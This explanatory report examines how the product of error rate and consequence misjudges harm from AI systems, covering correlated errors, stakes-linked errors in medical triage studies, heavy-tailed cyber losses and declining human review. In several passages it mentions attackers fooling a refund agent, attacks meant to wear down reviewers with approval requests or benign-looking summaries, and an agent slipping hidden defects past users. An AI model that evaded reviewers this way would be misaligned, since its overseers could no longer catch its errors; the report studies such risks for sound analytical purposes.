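# When error rate times consequence misjudges the harm an AI system can do

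## The formula and what it assumes

A common way to estimate how much harm an AI system will do is to multiply how often it errs by what an error costs. Take an AI agent that decides refund requests for an online shop. It makes 10,000 decisions a month, 1% of them are wrong, and a wrong one costs the shop $20. That comes to 100 wrong decisions and an expected loss of $2,000 a month. In general form:

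expected harm ≈ number of actions × average error rate × average consequence

This report calls the formula the product model. The model is appealing because it is practical. A different office can usually supply each of the three numbers, and the result is in dollars, so the shop can compare it with other costs. A human reviewer who would catch every error might cost $5,000 a month. If the errors cost less than that, the shop is better off paying for them.

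Strictly defined, expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability. The product model is a quick way to estimate that sum without listing the possibilities. It can fail because the estimate is bad. Even an exact estimate can mislead if expected harm is the wrong basis for the decision.

### An identity and a shortcut

Two formulas hide behind the same multiplication sign. One is exact:

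expected loss per decision = probability of error × mean loss given an error

The mean is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. The formula is exact because right decisions cause no loss, so the expected loss per decision equals the share of decisions that are wrong times the mean loss from a wrong decision. This holds regardless of why the agent errs or how unevenly the losses are spread.

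The other formula is a shortcut that multiplies the average error rate by either the average stakes of all the agent's actions (what would be lost if an action went wrong) or the typical loss from an error. People use it because its inputs are easier to get. A shop can read the average refund off its accounts, but to find the mean loss given an error, it has to trace the errors and work out what each one cost.

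The swap can go wrong in either place. Suppose half the requests have $10 at stake and half have $30, for an average of $20. If the agent errs equally often on both, the shortcut correctly gives $2,000. If all 100 errors fall on the $30 requests, the true figure is $3,000, though the error rate and the average refund haven't changed. Or suppose 99 of every 100 wrong refunds cost $10 and the other costs $1,010. The mean is still $20, but a manager asked what a wrong refund usually costs will say $10 and budget for half the actual loss.

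### Expected losses add, even when errors come together

Multiplying by 10,000 does not require the decisions to be independent. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other.

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the parts are connected. This rule is called the linearity of expectation. Suppose an AI system makes two decisions, each with a 1% chance of an error that costs $20. If the errors are independent, exactly one decision is wrong with probability 1.98% and both are wrong with probability 0.01%, so the expected loss is 0.0198 × $20 + 0.0001 × $40, or 40 cents. If a single flaw makes both decisions wrong 1% of the time and both are right otherwise, the expected loss is 0.01 × $40, which is also 40 cents. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, applies the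 rule to losses from AI and adds that dependence matters for everything about the loss except its mean.

Two agents with the same error rate can differ greatly over a month, depending on whether their errors are independent. Agents A and B each make 10,000 decisions a month and get 1% of them wrong in the long run. Agent A makes its errors independently, about 100 every month. Agent B makes no errors in 99 months out of 100, but in the remaining month a bad update makes it get all 10,000 decisions wrong.

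| Monthly loss | Agent A: independent errors | Agent B: errors all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Standard deviation | about $200 | about $19,900 |
| 99% quantile | about $2,500 | $0 |
| 99.9% quantile | about $2,600 | $200,000 |

The standard deviation measures how far a month's loss tends to lie from the mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A quantile is the value that a stated share of outcomes does not exceed. Agent A's 99% quantile is about $2,500, meaning that it loses no more than that in 99 months out of 100. Agent B's is zero, because it loses nothing in 99 months out of 100. A quantile can leave out a disaster that lies just beyond it, and the mean does not distinguish the two agents because it is the same for both.

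Agent B's errors are an extreme case of correlated errors, which occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Correlation alone does not change the expected total harm, provided the harms simply add up. But if the 5,000th wrong refund in a month empties the account from which the shop pays its suppliers, the damage is more than 5,000 times $20. Correlation then raises expected harm, because it makes months with that many errors more likely.

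### What the shortcut needs

For the product of three averages to be a sound basis for a decision, five things have to hold.

1. Error rates must be unrelated to stakes. The agent has to err as often on a $5 refund as on a $500 one, or else the shop has to measure the cost of actual errors and go back to the exact identity.
2. A sample of past errors must be able to reveal the mean loss. If no refund can exceed $50, a few hundred costed errors will do. If one error in 10,000 costs as much as all the others combined, a few hundred will probably contain no such error, and their average will come out at about half the true mean.
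3. Harms must add up, so that the hundredth error in a month does the same damage as the first.
4. Whoever bears the losses must be able to absorb them, and must face the same gamble often enough for good and bad months to even out. Agent B has about an 11% chance of at least one bad month in its first year. A shop with $50,000 in the bank gets little comfort from the quiet months that would have followed.
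5. Someone must know the error rate. If an audit of 500 randomly chosen decisions finds five errors, the best estimate is 1%, but the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%, or from $600 to $4,600 a month.

Even that last interval holds only if next month's requests resemble the audited ones. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation.

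Most of these conditions concern the accuracy of the estimate. If one of them fails, the product no longer equals expected harm, or nobody can tell whether it does. But if losses can't be absorbed or don't repeat, the product may equal expected harm exactly and still be a poor guide to what the shop should do.

Plenty of routine work comes close to meeting all five assumptions. An agent that settles small refunds under a hard limit, with a random monthly audit and a spending cap that stops a bad update within the hour, is a good candidate. So is software that sorts support tickets, where a mistake wastes a few minutes of someone's time. In these cases the product model is easy to use and about right, and a more elaborate analysis would mostly add work.

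Banks have used a product of this kind for decades to calculate expected loss, but they use a different measure to set capital. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the Federal Reserve System, give the standard formula for loans in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* and apply it to AI agents. The formula multiplies the probability that the borrower defaults by the fraction of the exposure lost in a default and by the amount exposed. A $100,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and 40% lost in default has an expected loss of $800. Lenders build that amount into the interest rate and set money aside for it. They hold capital to cover the gap between the mean loss and a high quantile, which is the 99.9% point in the regulatory formula. By that measure, agent A would need about $600 in capital on top of its expected loss, and agent B would need $198,000.

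### Kaplan and Garrick's objection

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), the paper that risk analysts usually cite for a definition of risk, argues against the older idea that risk is probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick, two consultants who drew many of their examples from nuclear power, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets.

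An analyst can use the set to draw a risk curve, which shows the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage. Agent A's curve stays near 100% up to about $1,500 and falls almost to zero by $2,600. Agent B's curve stays at 1% up to $200,000.

Kaplan and Garrick call the product definition misleading and prefer to say that "risk is probability and consequence". With a single scenario, the product equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. With many scenarios, it reduces the risk to the mean of the curve, but they regard the whole curve as the risk. They write that a single number is "not a big enough concept" to communicate it. They add that even one curve is not enough, because analysts rarely know the true frequency of each scenario. They therefore recommend a family of curves, each labelled with the analyst's confidence that the true curve lies below it.

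They also address the objection that any list of AI failures is finite, and the trouble may come from a scenario nobody thought of. They respond by adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like the rest, using as evidence the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. The product model has no such category, so its error rate covers only the kinds of error that somebody knew to count.

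The objection would stand even if the shop knew its mean loss perfectly. It is an objection to the mean as a description of risk, and a description does not settle a choice. Kaplan and Garrick concede that two curves which cross have no natural order, and that a decision-maker can force one by weighting the damages and taking an expected value, but with "a great loss of information". They would rather compare the curves for two designs and ask whether the difference is worth the extra money. That works for a board comparing two reactors but is harder for a company with hundreds of automated tasks to approve, which is one reason the single number is still used. Engineering students still learn both versions. TU Delft's online textbook page *Definition of Risk* multiplies probability by damage to get a risk in euros per year, then presents the set of scenarios as the more general definition.

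### The formula in law and in recent work on AI

European law is closer to Kaplan and Garrick than to the product. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the "combination" of a harm's probability and its severity. That combination could be a product, a table of likelihood against severity, or a rule that forbids certain severities at any probability. The definition was not coined for AI, since the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry quotes nearly the same words from the EU's general product safety regulation of 2023. A draft of the Act in Digital Policy Alert's database also defined "significant risk", by severity, intensity, probability, the duration of the effects and who would suffer them, but the final article does not. The amending regulation of July 2026, as EUR-Lex prints it, changes one other definition in Article 3 and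 adds two about company size, leaving the definition of risk unchanged. In the United States, NIST also leaves the arithmetic open, calling risk a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

Recent work on AI systems does multiply, usually with three factors. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the probability of harm in two:

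expected loss = probability of failure × probability that a failure leads to harm × mean severity of the harm

The middle factor is the useful addition because it separates the model's errors from what the surrounding system lets through. In their invented example, a lender's model handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each resulting harm costs $50,000 on average. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures go through, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With reviewers who catch 85% of failures, the expected loss drops to $225,000, even though the model is no more accurate. Likewise, if the payment system blocks three out of four wrong refunds by the refund agent, the expected loss falls from $2,000 to $500.

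Srivastava and Sah prove their formula with the same split into cases as the two-factor identity. They assume that harm happens only when a failure goes through, and that the degree of automation does not affect how often the model fails. They doubt the second assumption, since a firm that automates heavily may test either more or less than other firms. They are less convincing when they apply the formula to a real case. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah set that loss equal to the product of the three factors, solve for the probability of failure, and get about 98%. But the left side of the formula is an average over failures and non-failures, and $440 million is the loss from one failure. A failure could have cost that much even if its probability had been 1%, so we can infer little about the error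 rate from a single loss.

In the later R-BED paper, Srivastava drops both assumptions. Every factor depends on the whole configured system, and he treats harm that needs no failure separately. A refund agent that applies an unfair policy without mistakes has an error rate of zero, so its harm under the product model is also zero. Srivastava also treats misuse by outsiders separately, because the number of attempts depends on how easy the system is to exploit.

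The three-factor formula is exact only if the chance of harm is measured among actual failures and the severity among actual harms. Multiplying three overall averages reintroduces the shortcut. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, each with twelve steps at which it could do damage. In the 3% of sessions with an attacker, the chance of a harmful financial action rises from 0.4% to 18% per step, or from about 5% to about 91% over the session. The recoverable share of the damage also falls from 85% to 25%, and each harmful action reaches two and a half times as far. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, while the simulated mean is $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. The gap arises because the harmful actions cluster in the sessions where they do the most damage. The parameters are made up, so the ratio doesn't measure any real agent.

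## Errors that fall on the costliest actions

An AI agent with a low average error rate can still do a lot of damage if it errs most often when the stakes are highest. Multiplying the average error rate by the average consequence misses this extra harm, which a little algebra can express exactly.

### The missing term

Suppose each action has its own error rate and its own stakes, and an error loses everything at stake. The expected loss from one action is its error rate times its stakes, and the expected loss per action is the mean of those products. Now write each error rate as the average rate plus a deviation, and do the same for the stakes. Multiplying the two sums gives four terms. One is the product of the averages. Two others multiply a deviation by a constant, and they average to zero because deviations from a mean always do. The last is the average product of the two deviations,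 which statisticians call the covariance:

mean of (error rate × stakes) = mean error rate × mean stakes + covariance

The covariance is positive if error rates tend to be above average where stakes are above average, and negative if they tend to be below average there. Take an agent that handles 990 small actions and 10 large ones:

| | 990 small actions | 10 large actions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
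| Stakes per action | $10 | $10,000 | $109.90 on average |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 10% | 0.595% on average |
| Expected number of errors | 4.95 | 1 | 5.95 |
| Expected loss | $49.50 | $10,000 | $10,049.50 |

Multiplying the average error rate by the average stakes gives an expected loss of about $654 over 1,000 actions. The true expected loss is about $10,050, more than 15 times as much. The difference comes from the covariance between error rate and stakes, which is about $9.40 per action. With only two groups, the covariance is the product of the groups' shares of the actions, the gap in their error rates, and the gap in their stakes, or 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.095 × $9,990.

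The exact identity still holds. The mean loss given an error is about $1,689, and 5.95 errors at that average come to $10,050. But a company would have trouble learning the $1,689 from experience, because in about 35% of batches of 1,000 actions, none of the ten large actions goes wrong and the loss is around $50.

The average error rate is also a poor guide to progress. Halving the errors on small actions cuts the average rate by 42% but the expected loss by only 0.25%, while halving the errors on large actions cuts the average rate by only 8% but the expected loss by almost half.

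### Why errors and stakes often rise together

Large cases are usually rare, so developers have few examples for training and testing. They also tend to differ in kind from small ones. A shop that handles thousands of $20 refunds for things like shoes in the wrong size may see a $10,000 request a few times a year, and that request will probably involve a business customer and a disputed contract. The agent's record on small refunds is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle large ones.

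Adversaries make this worse. A fraudster who finds a message that fools the refund agent will use it on an expensive item, such as a television, before a cheap one. Nagaraj and Lee built this pattern into their simulated attacks. Attackers can also target the person checking the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with approval requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

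Benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to compare models, mostly don't show the covariance between errors and their consequences. If the score is the share of tasks passed, a $10 task counts as much as a $10,000 one, and developers may improve the score fastest by fixing failures on the many small tasks. Princeton University researchers testing the reliability of agents found that the newest models break rules much less often overall, but that wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. They warn that even infrequent severe failures can do enough harm to rule out deployment.

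### Evidence from medical triage

Medicine is well suited to checking for the covariance because physicians can roughly rank the stakes by grading each case's urgency before the test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a consumer health feature, launched by OpenAI in January 2026, judged how soon a patient needs care. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's sex or whether relatives played down the symptoms. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency, and half the vignettes had only one correct level.

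On those, ChatGPT Health gave the wrong level for 65% of nonurgent cases, 7% of semi-urgent ones, 23% of urgent ones and 52% of emergencies. The errors at the two ends have very different consequences. The system mostly told nonurgent patients to book an appointment they didn't need, and it sent none of them to an emergency department. In the emergencies it missed, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

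The least urgent cases also had a high error rate, so the covariance is smaller than one would expect from the 52% alone. Across all four levels, 162 of 480 answers (34%) were wrong. Even if only missed emergencies did harm, the expected harm would be about 1.5 times the estimate based on the overall rate.

The emergency figure also rests on only four vignettes, which cover an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test on textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the system missed none in 128 responses, and pooling the two sets lowers the miss rate to 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. They also suggest, but did not test, that extreme cases may be underrepresented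 in the training data.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that much of the result comes from the way the test asks its questions. The original prompt demanded a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. They ran the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variants, on six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not on ChatGPT Health itself. They changed the wording, the form of the answer, or both:

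| Wording and form of answer | Wrong on all 60 vignettes | Wrong on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 18% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 19% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 16% | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 21% | 50% |

With the original prompt, the models erred about as often on emergencies as on everything else. When they answered a patient's message in free text, they erred more than twice as often on emergencies as overall. So the same models on the same cases showed almost no covariance between error and consequence or a large one, depending on the format.

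The free-text errors were also mild. In each, the advice was to see someone that day, which the graders scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". In about 70% of the free-text answers to the emergency vignettes, a trip to the emergency department depended on something the patient still had to check, such as a blood sugar reading. A patient who follows that advice may come to very little harm. An error on a high-stakes case does not always cause all the harm that was possible, and a record of right and wrong answers can't show how much it caused.

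A test of newer models on respiratory questions suggests a positive covariance between error and consequence. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 failed to give an acceptable triage level in 11% of all responses and 16% of high-risk ones. The figures were 18% and 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 25% and 38% for Grok 4.1. Each model gave only 50 high-risk responses, so the size of the gap between the two rates is uncertain.

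None of these studies measures how much harm the errors would cause. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by the harm of taking or omitting them, across 100 cases drawn from requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Depending on the model, following the AI's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases. An error rate that counts only wrong actions would therefore leave out most of the severe errors, and a system that never recommended anything would get a perfect score.

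The main NOHARM score weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. Giving severe errors more weight is the right kind of correction, but Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, not because a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. If the real ratio is 1,000, the score still underweights severe errors. They also caution that their harm rates describe this set of cases and are not rates of actual injury.

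### When systems err less on what matters most

The covariance can also be negative, and then the product of averages overstates the harm. If the agent in the first example got only 0.05% of its large actions wrong, the expected loss would be about $100, but the product would be $545.

Some medical systems make fewer errors on the cases where errors do more harm. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested an assistant on 772 simulated encounters. The assistant gave advice that was not urgent enough in 6.9% of urgent cases and 18.4% of nonurgent ones. It still failed its safety target for urgent cases, because the developers required the upper end of the confidence interval to be below 5% and it was 9.8%. When errors and consequences have a negative covariance, multiplying their averages overstates the harm, but the actual harm may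 still be unacceptable.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time. They recognised emergencies well but had more trouble telling routine appointments from cases that could wait at home. Half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a system that always said "go to the emergency department" would have scored 50% without missing an emergency. Caution can easily produce a negative covariance between error and consequence, but it also crowds emergency departments.

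The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that the tools rated 2% to 17% of cases as less urgent than they were. None of the studies it covers reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. In one study, 14 of 126 assessments understated the urgency, but none of those 14 involved life-threatening symptoms. This is reassuring, but a rare but disastrous error could easily fail to appear in only 126 assessments.

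An agent can also ask for help when more is at stake. The *Singapore Consensus* summarises Anthropic data suggesting that the company's agents check in with users more often as tasks become more complex. But a complex task isn't necessarily a high-stakes one, and an agent that asks for help only when it expects to fail has to know when it will fail. The Princeton University researchers found that agents' stated confidence has come closer to their average accuracy, but that their ability to tell which tasks they will get wrong has improved little and has worsened on some benchmarks.

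A fixed rule avoids the problem, because software can check the size of a refund without predicting whether the agent will make a mistake. If a reviewer checks the ten large actions and catches nine errors in ten, the expected loss falls from $10,050 to about $1,050, with ten reviews instead of 1,000. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention in this way, before consequential changes that are hard to reverse and where uncertainty is high, since much of an agent's value comes from not having to inspect every step. The rule only works if the stakes are visible, and a limit on the amount will not stop a $5 refund that exposes a customer's bank details.

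Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Stakes that rise as errors become rarer

The stakes of a system's actions can depend on its error rate, because people decide what to delegate partly by how well the system has done. As errors become rarer, people hand over more valuable tasks and check less of the work. A forecast of harm that multiplies next year's error rate by this year's stakes will then be too low.

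The refund agent from the earlier example makes 10,000 decisions a month, with a 1% error rate and a $20 loss per error. If staff catch 80% of the errors, 20 get through and cost $400. If a new model then cuts the error rate to 0.1%, staff may relax and catch only 20% of the errors, and the shop may let the agent handle bigger orders, on which a wrong refund costs $100. Eight errors would then get through and cost $800, so the shop would lose twice as much even though the agent makes a tenth as many errors. The change may still be worthwhile, since the shop saves staff time and settles bigger claims faster. But the shop would be wrong to budget $40, which is what the new error rate implies if nothing else changes.

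Some evidence suggests that this pattern holds across the whole industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the largest losses from single incidents appear to have risen. To estimate the fall in the incident rate, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where the lead author works, built an incident index from a public incident database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a usage index from user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. Incidents grew about 3.8-fold and usage about 19-fold.

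Trout and colleagues call the result directional and give many caveats. They have three annual data points, with some of the 2023 data missing. The incident index counts misuse that a company blocked and allegations in court along with harm that happened. The usage index mostly reflects consumer use, but they are mainly interested in businesses, which have reason to keep failures quiet. They also think the incident rate fell partly because people learned where AI works, which would lower the rate even if the models had not improved.

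The decline remains when the researchers drop any one data source, but it reverses when they drop both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only the two companies' disclosures. They attribute the reversal partly to the missing 2023 data. A comparison within one company gives a much smaller decline. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about 12%.

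The evidence that losses are growing consists mostly of examples. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false claims in AI search results, which it alleges cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful death suits against AI companies have followed, and some could settle for millions, according to the report. But with nearly four times as many incidents, the largest one would tend to be larger even if the typical incident had not changed. The amounts in lawsuits are also claims, not measured losses. Several of the report's authors work for insurers or brokers, and both findings help the case for AI insurance, because growing losses make cover look necessary while a falling incident rate makes agents look insurable.

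Even if the 80% is right, total harm could have risen or fallen. The mean loss per incident would have to rise fivefold to cancel the reduction in harm per unit of use. But use grew so much that total harm rose unless the mean loss fell by almost three quarters. The report doesn't estimate the mean loss, though it warns that rare, very large losses could come to dominate it.

It is easier to observe how people's checking changes with experience, especially with coding agents that ask permission before running commands. Anthropic studied this in its own product, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so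 they may be replacing one kind of oversight with another. Claude Code asks for approval by default, according to Anthropic's text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so part of the rise may come from users adjusting a setting as they get to know the product.

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of AI described checking important work more closely but relaxing after repeated success. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Closer checks on important work would make the covariance negative, provided they find the errors. In a second study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect and sometimes failed visibly. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling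 highly confident. Some interviewees said that an obvious mistake had prompted them to start checking again, and a more reliable agent gives its users fewer of those prompts.

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Because 83% of the dangerous commands were already getting through at the start, this decline raised the number that got through by only about 14%. The same relative decline would increase missed errors much more among reviewers who begin by catching most of them.

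Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers weren't risking their own work. Fatigue within a session is also different from trust that builds over months. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. They may be paying more attention to the bigger decision, or the plans may contain more to disagree with.

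Over longer periods, people may also lose the ability to check. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983, writing about industrial automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and much of the evidence on AI agents is still early. If the paper is right, a shop that brings back its old checks after a costly error can't count on its staff to catch 80% of the errors again, at least at first.

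## Consequences with heavy tails

Even if the refund agent errs equally often on small and large requests, the shop has to estimate the mean loss from the errors it has seen. When a few errors cost thousands of times as much as a typical one, that estimate can stay far too low for years.

Statisticians say that such losses have a heavy tail: very large values are rare, but common enough to dominate the total.

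### The Pareto distribution

The standard example is the Pareto distribution. Every loss is at least some minimum, and larger losses become rarer at a steady rate:

chance of a loss above x = (minimum ÷ x)^a

The power a is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is ten times as rare if a is 1, and a hundred times as rare if a is 2.

Sorting the losses into bands, from 1 to 10 times the minimum, from 10 to 100 times, and so on, shows when the mean is finite. Losses in each band are ten times as large as in the band before and 10^a times as rare. If a is above 1, each band adds less to the mean than the one before, and the mean is a ÷ (a − 1) times the minimum. If a is 1 or less, each band adds at least as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. The variance depends on squared losses, which grow a hundredfold from band to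 band, so it is finite only if a is above 2.

With losses measured in multiples of the minimum, a few exponents give very different pictures:

| Tail exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of the mean from the worst 1 in 1,000 losses | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1% | finite |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 3% | infinite |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 10% | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 53% | infinite |
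| 0.74 | 2.6 | infinite | undefined | infinite |

The medians hardly differ. With an exponent of 1.1 and a minimum loss of $10, half of all errors cost less than $19, but the mean is $110. More than half of that mean comes from the one error in 1,000 that costs over about $5,300, and 28% comes from the costliest one in a million. A manager who budgets for the median error will set aside about a sixth of what the shop needs.

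### Why a short record usually understates the mean

Suppose the shop has recorded the cost of 500 errors from this distribution. There is a 61% chance that none of them is among the worst 1 in 1,000, in which case their average will probably be near $51, less than half the true mean. Overall, about nine in ten records of 500 errors have an average below $110. The rest contain an enormous loss, which can push their average far above the true mean. Averaged over all possible records, the estimate equals the true mean, but the shop has only one record to estimate from.

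With a tail exponent of 1.1, more data improves the estimated average loss very slowly. Halving the typical error takes about 2,000 times as many losses, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

Analysts can instead estimate the tail exponent from the largest losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of the field, describes the usual method, the Hill estimator. The analyst takes the largest few losses, divides each by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of those ratios and inverts the result. A rough guide is to use the top 1% to 5% of the record, which for 500 errors means 5 to 25 losses. Even with 25, an estimate of 1.0 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.4, so the shop could not tell whether its mean loss was finite.

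Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, proposed a correction for losses that look as if they had an infinite mean but have a known upper limit. Deaths in a war are an example, since they cannot exceed the world's population. The average of past losses leaves out everything between the largest loss so far and the limit. To include it, Taleb and Cirillo first stretch the scale, with L as the smallest loss and H as the limit:

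stretched loss = L − H × ln((H − loss) ÷ (H − L))

If the smallest loss is 1 and the limit is 1,000,000, a loss of 1,000 hardly changes, a loss of 900,000 becomes 2.3 million, and the limit becomes infinite. They then fit a Pareto-type tail to the largest stretched losses, convert the fitted distribution back to the original scale and compute its mean. They call this the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

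*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applies the method to 565 armed conflicts of the past 2,000 years, with each toll scaled up to today's population. The fitted tail exponent was about 0.63. Conflicts above the paper's main threshold of 145,000 casualties had an observed mean of 17.7 million casualties and a shadow mean of 36.9 million, about twice as high. The ratio of shadow mean to observed mean ranged from 1.85 to 2.88 across other thresholds.

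The correction depends on the assumption that the fitted tail continues past the largest event on record. The worst conflict in the data killed 19% of the people then alive, and the method extends the curve from there to 100%. The exact limit matters less, because raising it from 7.2 billion people to 9 billion increases the shadow mean by only about 9%.

### A tail exponent for cyber losses

Cyber losses are a natural comparison for AI harm, since both come from software that many organisations share. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues tested whether large cyber events follow a power law, as the tail of a Pareto distribution does. Only 24 cyber catastrophes are on record over 30 years, too few for a good test, so they added smaller events. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into one-off losses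 and losses that shared a cause with others, which gave them over 150 events with at least two victims, covering more than 5,000 claims. They checked 600 of the labels by hand and found four mistakes.

They report an exponent of 1.74 for the density, which describes how likely events are near a given size. The tail exponent, which describes how likely events are above a given size, is one lower, at 0.74. One of their equations uses 1.74 where 0.74 belongs, but they correctly state beside it that an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare.

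The size of the consequences grows faster than their probability falls, so each tenfold band of size adds about 1.8 times as much to the mean as the band below it. If the tail went on forever, the mean would be infinite.

Henderson and colleagues draw a less alarming conclusion. They take MOVEit, the event with the most victims in their data, and assume for a worst-case estimate that it cost $2 billion. An event 100 times as large would then cost $200 billion and occur about once every 206 years. Two natural disasters in the past 20 years have cost more than that. But by the same fit, an event 1,000 times as large as MOVEit, costing $2 trillion, would occur about once every 906 years. On average, the $200 billion events would cost about $1 billion a year and the $2 trillion events about $2.2 billion. A worst case that stops at $200 billion therefore leaves out the larger part of the expected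 loss. Both annual figures are uncertain, since the standard deviations of the two return periods are 621 and 4,486 years.

The infinite mean also depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that losses follow a power law. The data are consistent with one, but two alternatives with finite means fitted slightly better, though not significantly so. One was the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The other was a power law with a cut-off that makes the largest events much rarer.

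The second step is from victims to dollars. Insurance pays nothing below the deductible and nothing above the policy limit, so claims don't show the true size of a loss. Henderson and colleagues counted victims instead, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. All four known catastrophes of the period were in their top ten, which supports using victims in place of losses, but CrowdStrike cost more than MOVEit with fewer victims. If ten times as many victims meant less than 5.5 times the loss, the mean loss would be finite even though the mean number of victims was infinite. This could happen, because companies that hear of a spreading attack can switch off their computers, as some did during the NotPetya attack of 2017. However, Chen and Wang cite earlier studies of cyber losses that estimated a tail exponent between 0.6 and 0.7, which means an even heavier tail.

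### When the largest possible loss sets the mean

The world contains a finite amount of money, so no financial loss is unbounded. Chen and Wang accept this but still defend infinite-mean models, because such models often fit the data best and because the average of real losses can keep rising as more losses are recorded. For a decision-maker, an infinite mean in the model is a sign that the true mean depends on the largest possible loss.

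The means below assume a cap on losses, so any loss that would have exceeded the cap equals it instead. All figures are multiples of the minimum loss.

| Cap on a single loss | Mean with exponent 1.1 | Mean with exponent 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.5 | 137 |
| None | 11 | infinite |

With an exponent of 0.74, the median loss is 2.6 times the minimum under all of these caps, so the shop can't tell from ordinary errors whether its mean loss is 10, 39 or 137 times the minimum. It has to find out how bad a single error could get, which it can't learn by working on the error rate.

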